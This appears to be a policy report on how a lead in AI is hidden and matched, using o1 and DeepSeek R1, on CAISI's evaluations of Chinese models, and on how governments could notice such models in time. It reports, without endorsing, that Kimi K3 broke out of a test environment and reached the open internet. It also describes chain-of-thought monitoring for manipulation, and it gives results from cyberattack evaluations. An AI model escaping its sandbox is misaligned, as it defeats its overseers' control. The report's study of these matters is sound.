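There is much less evidence about officials. Axios reported alarm in Washington on the day of the release, but quoted no official.

The forecasts that K3 upset may have been less wrong than they looked. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Training such a model takes longer than a few days, so Anthropic must have been well into developing it when K3 appeared. The public rankings covered only released models, so they understated how far Moonshot was behind what American companies had already built.

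## What does the case show about hiding a lead?

DeepSeek published most of its methods, but OpenAI sold o1 for months without publishing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched o1 anyway. R1 is evidence that nobody can hide a lead in AI, but only for capabilities that outsiders can try for themselves.

### What OpenAI hid, and for how long

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and published test results for the full o1 model, which it was still preparing. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the approach only in broad terms. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought well. Two charts showed that accuracy on AIME rose as more computing was used for this training and as more was used for thinking about each question. OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded answers, what data it had used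 or how large the model was.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning and gave users a summary written by a model. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable. It did not want to show users the unpolished reasoning that resulted. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not read.

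| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview online | 69 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 130 |

The 69 days between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview make DeepSeek look faster than it was, because R1-Lite-Preview still lagged behind o1-preview in science and logic. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are a better measure, because R1 came close to the finished o1 on most of DeepSeek's tests.

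Neither interval measures how long it takes to build a reasoning model from nothing, because both companies had started earlier. DeepSeek published its training algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI reportedly made its discovery in the summer of 2023, which would give it a lead of about a year and a half. That probably overstates the lead, because DeepSeek must have had working versions of R1 before it released one.

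### What OpenAI told officials

Before o1-preview came out, OpenAI privately told senior US officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, said at a conference in Washington in June 2025 that her team had held these talks.

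R1 arrived a little over four months after o1-preview, and slightly longer after those conversations, so the estimate was about right. Mulligan was recalling the estimate nine months later, and it makes her employer look good. But she also volunteered that OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to catch up first. She called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

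Whether DeepSeek was the first to catch up depends on what counts as catching up. Google released its reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month after DeepSeek's preview but a month before R1.

An official could have believed OpenAI's estimate and still been surprised by R1. Most people who heard that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors would have thought first of Google or Anthropic, and assumed that Chinese companies were further behind. Whoever wrote the November forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Someone who believed that in September 2024 would not have expected a Chinese equivalent of o1 before September 2025.

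### How a competitor can match a hidden method

OpenAI showed competitors that such a model was possible when it released o1. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that copying something that already works is relatively easy, according to the newsletter International Intrigue. Zegart made the same point about DeepSeek in her podcast with Economy. DeepSeek's researchers knew that o1 existed, so they could set out to recreate it.

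An invented example shows how much this knowledge helps. Suppose a company has five ideas for training a reasoning model, and at most one of them works. Before o1, it thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works, or 4% for each. After o1, it is sure that one works but does not know which. It tries them in turn.

| Ideas that have already failed | Chance that the next one works, before o1 | Chance that the next one works, after o1 |
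|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 33% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 100% |

Before o1, the company's last idea has less than a 5% chance of working after four failures, so the company might sensibly give up. Once o1 is out, the same four failures mean the last idea is certain to work. A real company could never be sure that the right method was on its list, but the example shows why a demonstration makes people more willing to persist after failures. DeepSeek had such failures when it developed R1, as two of the methods it tried did not work.

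OpenAI had also told competitors roughly where to look by disclosing that o1 used large-scale reinforcement learning and that longer thinking helped. It also published o1's AIME scores under different ways of choosing answers. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked the best of 1,000. GPT-4o had solved 12%, so a careful reader could see from the 74% figure that most of the improvement did not depend on choosing among many answers.

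The other ingredients were mostly public already. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. LeCun had a motive to say this, because Meta published its models and was under pressure to explain why. But DeepSeek's papers support his claim, since GRPO modifies an existing algorithm and mixture-of-experts models are older than the company.

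A competitor can also study a product's outputs. Anyone could buy access to o1-preview, give it and their own model the same problems, and compare the answers. Customers could see from the bill how much hidden reasoning the model had done, and OpenAI had published several complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning in its announcement. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek went much further and extracted the hidden reasoning.

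### How much time did secrecy buy?

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek said in its announcement that it was fully disclosing R1's training techniques. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* translates the announcement from Chinese. DeepSeek also let customers train other models on R1's outputs.

Others followed almost at once. Mercer and colleagues describe the first result, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 25 January, in which a model with 7 billion parameters began to write long chains of thought and reflect on its own answers after training on only 8,000 problems from MATH. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to replicate R1, and one of its researchers told Fortune (2025) that the work was "going quite fast".

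A small Hong Kong replication of R1, whose method was public, took five days, while a full-scale match for o1, whose method was secret, took 130 days. But secrecy gained OpenAI much less time than that difference suggests. The Hong Kong model was tiny compared with R1, and five days is so short that the researchers may well have started before R1 came out.

DeepSeek also had to finish V3-Base before it could train R1 on it, and it released V3 only 25 days before R1. If OpenAI had published its whole method in September, DeepSeek could have avoided some failed experiments and perhaps produced a better preview in November, but it could hardly have released R1 much before V3-Base was ready. OpenAI's secrecy may therefore have delayed R1 by only a few weeks, though nobody outside DeepSeek has the information to confirm this.

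Hiding its models' reasoning became less valuable to OpenAI once anyone could read R1's. By 12 February, OpenAI was showing users a more detailed version of the chain of thought of o3-mini, its newest reasoning model, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Altman had also told Reddit users that OpenAI would produce better models, but "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in ...", Fortune reported (2025).

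### Can anyone keep such a technology in?

Zegart drew a stronger conclusion in her conversation with Economy, calling AI a technology that "naturally diffuses" and saying that a country cannot keep it to itself. Governments can lock up nuclear material, but much of what it takes to build an AI model is in people's heads. She had leaned towards pausing and protecting the technology, but DeepSeek changed her mind, and she now thinks the United States should concentrate on moving faster.

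Economy asked whether American companies shouldn't protect their intellectual property, given how often Chinese companies had taken it. Zegart accepted that this was a legitimate worry, as was the risk of releasing an unsafe model that nobody could take back, but she still thought secrecy was a losing strategy for companies.

Her finding that DeepSeek's staff had trained mostly in China doesn't fit well with the point that researchers carry methods in their heads. There is no sign that any of them brought OpenAI's method home from the United States. If they found it independently, as DeepSeek's account suggests, R1 shows that good researchers can rediscover a method, but not that its inventors will inevitably leak it.

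A more serious objection is that OpenAI was selling o1. DeepSeek could learn from the public results, test the product and measure its own progress against it. None of this would have been possible if OpenAI had kept o1 secret and used it only internally. R1 is therefore good evidence that a developer can't keep a capability to itself for long while selling it to the public, but very weak evidence about a capability the developer never shows to anyone.

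Similar cases involving other AI models don't show how often competitors quickly match secret leads, because people can only count the leads they know about. Suppose developers gain 20 large leads, reveal ten and keep ten secret. Competitors match nine of the ten revealed leads within six months. A researcher who studied the public record would conclude that 90% of leads disappear quickly, but the record would look the same whether competitors had matched nine of the ten secret leads or none of them.

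This is a selection problem, and commercial AI makes it worse. A company usually has to sell a model to earn back what it cost, so its leads tend to become public. An intelligence agency doesn't need to sell its models, and neither does a company that makes more money by using a model than by selling it.

Leads that were kept secret and later became public give a rough idea of how long a developer can hide one. If OpenAI did make its discovery in the summer of 2023, it kept the method private for about a year before releasing o1-preview. A more recent example is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had not yet released when Kimi K3 came out. These cases show that developers can hide leads for months, but not how many leads have stayed hidden for years, because the public would not have heard of those.

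The US government may now be keeping some models from the public as well. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei, who names no sources, also reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, any list of released models leaves out some that developers had finished or nearly finished.

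### Could a state rely on being ignored?

Few people were interested in DeepSeek in 2024, which gave it a different kind of cover. Even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who write the newsletter ChinaTalk. DeepSeek could therefore publish nearly everything without alarming American officials or investors.

A government might deliberately try to hide a lead by letting its researchers publish in specialist journals, avoiding publicity and hoping that foreign officials keep looking elsewhere. This has advantages over secrecy. The researchers could get help from colleagues abroad, nobody would have to guard the results, and there would be no spy scandal if a foreign government found out.

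Most readers of specialist papers are other specialists, including competitors such as Anthropic, which noticed DeepSeek's V3 model in December. A country that relied on its papers being overlooked could hide its progress from politicians while revealing it to the companies best able to copy it.

It would also have little control over when people started paying attention. On 20 January 2025, most of the people interested in R1 worked on AI or followed it closely. A week later, R1 was moving share prices around the world. By 28 January, investors were telling Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek could make venture-capital firms rethink how they funded companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

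If a project has a 5% chance of attracting attention each week, it has about a 66% chance of staying unnoticed for eight weeks but only a 7% chance of staying unnoticed for a year. The 5% is invented, and a cautious government could lower it, although a project becomes harder to overlook as it succeeds. DeepSeek made itself easier to notice by offering a free app to the public, whereas V3, which got less publicity, went almost unnoticed outside the field for a month.

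Being ignored might be enough for a plan that takes only a few months, such as buying chips before a rival government bans their sale, but it is a poor basis for one that takes years. It also probably works only once. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, investors took about a day to react.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic tried something between OpenAI's approach to o1 and complete secrecy. They announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

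They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

| | o1 in September 2024 | The weaknesses in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies revealed | Test results, the broad approach and examples of reasoning | That weaknesses exist and that researchers found them while testing AI models |
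| What they withheld | The training method and most of the reasoning | The algorithms, the methods and the dates |
| Could outsiders try it? | Yes, from the first day | No |
| Main reason for withholding | Monitoring, users' experience and competitive advantage | To avoid helping attackers |
| Has anyone else matched it? | DeepSeek, after 130 days | Nobody has said so publicly |

A foreign laboratory still learns from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models can help find them. But it has much less to go on than DeepSeek had with o1, because it can't test the discovery and doesn't know which algorithm to attack.

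There are some clues about which encryption methods have the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses are not in the new standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, another branch of cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA had published guidance on 2 December telling operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods. Some of those methods are widely used to secure websites. The guidance covers methods that the government had not approved, so a method's inclusion does not show that it has the new weaknesses.

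Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately. They have not said whether they found the same weakness, but if they did so within a few months of each other, a third company with an equally good model could probably find it too. They did point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

This secret had partly leaked before the companies confirmed it. VandeHei dates the private conversations between AI companies and the government to the summer and says that the secret held for months. But by late November there were rumours that AI companies were withholding discoveries about encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks that much of the early talk came from people misreading Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had written that the companies were almost certainly withholding something big. The rumours were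 right that there were secret discoveries but wrong about many of the details. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), one rumour was that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics with consequences for encryption.

A related episode that week shows how little information can give away a secret. When Anthropic was about to publish its lattice research, Charles Hoskinson, who had been told about it in advance, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. You can't read the text from the code, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how someone else used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

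OpenAI's published scores for o1 had similarly helped DeepSeek, which could try different training methods and see which brought its own model up to o1's results. Someone looking for a weakness in cryptography does not even need a published result for comparison, because they can confirm that an attack works by running it on a test case.

As of 6 December, the public does not know how serious the weaknesses are or whether anyone outside the two companies and the governments they have informed has found them. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration had asked them to pause this research, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

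The companies also need to keep this secret only until people have switched to the new standards, and they plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. If another laboratory needed 130 days from the announcement, as DeepSeek did with o1, it would find the weaknesses in mid-April, before that period ends. It could take much longer because it has so little to work from. Or it may have found them already and kept quiet, as Anthropic and OpenAI did until this month.

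## What would it take to notice the next such model in time?

People who proposed remedies after R1 mostly agreed that the evidence had been public, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. A warning works only if someone in government reads the public material, understands it and reports it to a senior official who believes it. Each proposal would fix one or two of those steps.

### Four sets of proposals

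Fist thought the main weakness was a lack of understanding. In April 2025 he proposed to Congress a technical team that would test foreign models and use research papers, code, weights and indirect signs to predict what unreleased ones could do. The team would draw on the intelligence agencies and American developers, and advise on details such as the technical limits in export controls. He wanted to recruit people who had worked on the most advanced models, so he suggested housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that can hire flexibly and pays relatively well.

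The same month, the House select committee on competition with China devoted the second of its two recommendations to strategic surprise. It wanted the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor China's progress by identifying the researchers, data centres, energy projects and chip-smuggling networks most important to that progress. It also wanted the national security agencies to include advanced AI in their planning exercises and prepare contingency plans. These proposals cover collecting information and preparing to act, but include little about the steps in between.

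An article in The Cipher Brief proposed that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, report every year on the technologies that would matter most, and that the agencies reset their collection priorities to match. It also proposed letting analysts talk to American companies with less paperwork. Easier contact looks like the better idea. Only two months passed between DeepSeek's preview and R1, so a yearly report could have missed both, but an analyst could have called someone at Anthropic in December and learned that V3 was good.

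Langan Riekhof and Lin focus on belief. They recommend red teaming, in which scientists and engineers put themselves in a competitor's place and work out what they could build under its constraints. In 2024, an agency could have given some American engineers DeepSeek's papers and a budget of 2,048 H800 chips, and asked how close they could get to o1. The exercise fails if the players approach the problem as they normally would, and engineers used to plentiful chips might well have done so. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers, and reviews of why leaders ignored a warning as well as why analysts failed to give one.

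| Proposal | Link it would mend |
|---|---|
| Technical team (Fist) | Understanding |
| Monitoring by the Commerce Department (select committee) | Reading |
| Yearly assessments (The Cipher Brief) | Reading and passing up |
| Easier contact with companies (The Cipher Brief) | Understanding |
| Red teams and a devil's advocate (Langan Riekhof and Lin) | Belief |

Reading the research probably needed the least improvement, since Biden's AI advisers had read DeepSeek's papers. Passing the findings up to senior officials needed the most, and only the yearly assessments address that directly. Another way to inform senior officials is to test a model and publish the result, so that they can learn of it from the news.

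### What the government did

The Trump administration took up the testing part of Fist's proposal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan assigned the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the select committee, quoted the instruction in a letter to the commerce secretary. CAISI was to study frontier Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for evaluations of the models' national security risks, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Neither source mentions an instruction to predict models before their release, which was the more ambitious half of the proposal.

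By mid-August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models, by the count in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

| Model | Released | Evaluation published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
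| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

The first evaluation came far too late to show how close R1 had been to American models when it appeared in January. CAISI tested R1 and two newer DeepSeek models against American ones that included GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than six months after R1. It found DeepSeek behind on performance, cost and security, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

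CAISI was much faster with the next Chinese model it tested, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. People were debating whether the model was a second DeepSeek moment, and five weeks later CAISI published its evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

By June 2026, CAISI had published three assessments. CNAS complained that month that all three had come out weeks or months after the models' release, although CAISI had already finished the technical work. The complaint is fair for the first two but harsh for the V4 Pro assessment, which took a week. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish assessments within 72 hours.

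How much difference would speed have made in the winter of 2024–25? The table applies three of these delays to DeepSeek's releases.

| Delay | R1-Lite-Preview (20 November) | V3 (26 December) | R1 (20 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 23 November | 29 December | 23 January |
| 7 days | 27 November | 2 January | 27 January |
| 31 days | 21 December | 26 January | 20 February |

If CAISI had evaluated R1 as fast as it has evaluated any model, it would have published the results on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Even meeting the 72-hour target would have given officials only a few days to absorb the news. Testing the earlier models would have given them far more time, and it was practical. One person could have tested the free preview on all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME in an afternoon. How quickly evaluators work after a release therefore matters less than whether anybody thinks a preview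 from a little-known company is worth testing.

### Why independent tests help

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is the clearest example of what outside testing adds to a developer's own results. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

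CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so a developer could not easily have prepared for them. Most of the disagreement came from unfamiliar problems:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
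| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

R1 had a similar profile, with scores close to o1's in mathematics and a much wider gap on ARC Prize's puzzles.

CAISI combined the results of many tests into one number using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

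CAISI's findings warrant some suspicion because it belongs to a department whose secretary wants American models to win. But CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with a model that OpenAI had released only six months earlier. An agency intent on reassuring people would probably not have published either result.

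Figures like "eight months behind" can also distort policy. CNAS argues that relying on relative rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that they should ask what Chinese models can do. This seems right for judging the danger of cyberattacks. But it would not have helped much with R1, because China's relative position was what surprised people, so anyone trying to foresee another R1 needs the ranking too.

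### The fight over publication

In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask that publication resume, and mentioned CAISI's work on Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

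The pause did not last, at least for Chinese models. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. The nine-day gap may have been due to the dispute or just to ordinary checking. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published early results for Kimi K3.

That second report shows what testers can do in a week, before they can download a model. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a few tests, all on cyberattacks. K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the entire attack once in ten attempts. The testers called these results preliminary in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment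 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An official could have learned a good deal from them about the threat from hackers, but not about whether China had caught up in general. In August, according to Khanna, a researcher reported that K3 had broken out of a test environment and reached the open internet, which the week of testing had not revealed.

Khanna mainly complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship, the one subject singled out in the passage he quoted from the AI Action Plan. He also listed its changes of leadership. One director lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. CAISI had got faster despite this turmoil, but such an office would probably struggle to keep the young specialists Fist wanted to recruit.

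A pause in publication would hinder warnings more than it might seem to, because if CAISI reported only to its superiors, each finding would again have to pass through people who may not think it important enough to mention. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but a Chinese model's mathematics score would not help one.

### A different worry in Congress

On 21 July 2026, five days after K3's release, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on new threats to the United States. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the former officials who testified on AI talked mostly about Chinese spies stealing from American companies. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, agreed that private companies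 had become targets and criticised the administration for relaxing chip controls.

Better protection against spies might lengthen an American lead, but it would not help anyone notice that the lead had gone. It may even encourage the old assumption that Chinese developers advance only by taking other people's work, although DeepSeek's staff were mostly educated in China and published an algorithm they had developed themselves.

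In November, two Republican committee chairmen turned to a third problem, American companies' dependence on Chinese models. Their joint report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), begins by complaining that Washington understands foreign technology only once it is everywhere. It gives the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE as its example, but the House's own intelligence committee had publicly warned about both companies in 2012. Despite that early warning, American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress took years to pay for removing it.

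### Most alarms would be false

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that papers, patents and commercial activity already give ample early warning, and that the hard part is sorting through them. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). That is about 150 models a year, not including those from smaller companies and universities.

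A hypothetical office reviews 200 claims a year that a model has matched the best in the world, and five of them are true. The office catches 90% of the true claims and wrongly flags only 10% of the false ones.

| | Real | Not real | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 195 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Flagged once | 4.5 | 19.5 | 24 | 19% |
| Flagged again by a second test | 4.05 | 1.95 | 6 | 68% |

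After the first screen, about four in five alarms are false because so many of the claims screened were false. An official who received two such alarms a month would soon discount them, as Israeli commanders did in 1973.

Adding a second test with the same accuracy raises the share of correct alarms from 19% to 68%, but it also means missing almost one real case a year instead of one every two years. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Rerunning a public test for which a company has already published its score mainly confirms that the company reported the score truthfully. CAISI's unpublished tests come closer to an independent check.

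Whether 19% is good enough depends on how the official plans to respond. Let C be the loss from responding to a false alarm, L the loss from ignoring a true one, and p the chance that the alarm is true. Responding is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, so p must exceed C / (C + L). Say L is 20. If the response is a week of testing the model, C might be 1, and responding is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being true. If the response is a new set of export controls or a crash programme, C might be 10, and the threshold rises to 33%. At 19%, the office should therefore test everything it flags, but recommend drastic action only when the second test confirms the alarm.

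Between rival states, C can be much larger than it looks to one government. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the fear had helped justify a large American build-up, and the Soviet Union had to respond. A government that wrongly concluded China had overtaken it in AI might push its own developers to shorten their safety tests and release models sooner. Chinese developers would see the rush without knowing a mistake had caused it, and could reasonably conclude that they had to hurry too.

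A state that publishes its evaluations lowers this risk a little, because the other side can see what it believes and correct it. DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro differed by six months, and anyone can compare their published scores to investigate why.

### Work that nobody publishes

Nobody can test a model without access to it, or read about a result that its discoverers keep secret. But a lack of expected papers sometimes suggests that researchers are withholding a result.

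In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their work had become secret because the United States was trying to build a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy, since American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. It is unclear how much his letter influenced Stalin, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on research into a uranium bomb.

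Flyorov's inference was strong because there were few innocent explanations for the silence. War work on radar might have reduced the number of papers, but it would hardly have stopped publication across a whole field that had been producing dozens. AI companies, by contrast, stop publishing for many reasons. They want to keep a method from competitors, as OpenAI did with o1, or a key researcher leaves, or they are preparing to sell shares.

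Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In another invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has made a secret breakthrough, and a 60% chance that the developer would stop publishing if it had.

| Chance of silence without a breakthrough | Chance of a breakthrough, given silence |
|---|---|
| 20% (an AI company) | 14% |
| 2% (closer to Flyorov's case) | 61% |

At 14%, silence is a reason to look more closely at a company and not much more.

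There is little evidence so far that Chinese developers in general have stopped publishing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, found that most of them publish their models' code and weights. This is weaker reassurance than a steady supply of technical papers would be, because a company can release both and still hide how it trained the model. Chinese developers publish far less about safety. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models, and found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Those totals cover almost six years together, so they cannot show whether Chinese developers have become more secretive. They do show that missing safety results are useless as a signal, because analysts can notice that a developer has gone silent only if it used to publish.

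For the same reason, analysts would do better to follow individual researchers than to count papers. They could start with Zegart's list of the people named on DeepSeek's papers. If 30 of them stopped publishing in the same few months without turning up at another company, that would be much closer to what Flyorov saw than a fall in the number of papers from Hangzhou would be.

Other signs of a new model do not depend on publication. The Washington Times reported that in June 2025 the intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published the addresses, computing capacity and operating status of China's 207 AI data centres. The select committee had asked for this kind of monitoring two months earlier. It would help to reveal a secret project that needed an enormous amount of computing, but it would not have revealed V3, whose 2,048 chips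 were too few to stand out among 207 data centres.

Someone can have good reason to suspect that work is being hidden and still not know what it is. Flyorov could guess because he had worked on fission and knew which experiments the Americans should have been reporting by 1942. An official without that training could have looked through the same journals without noticing that anything was missing.
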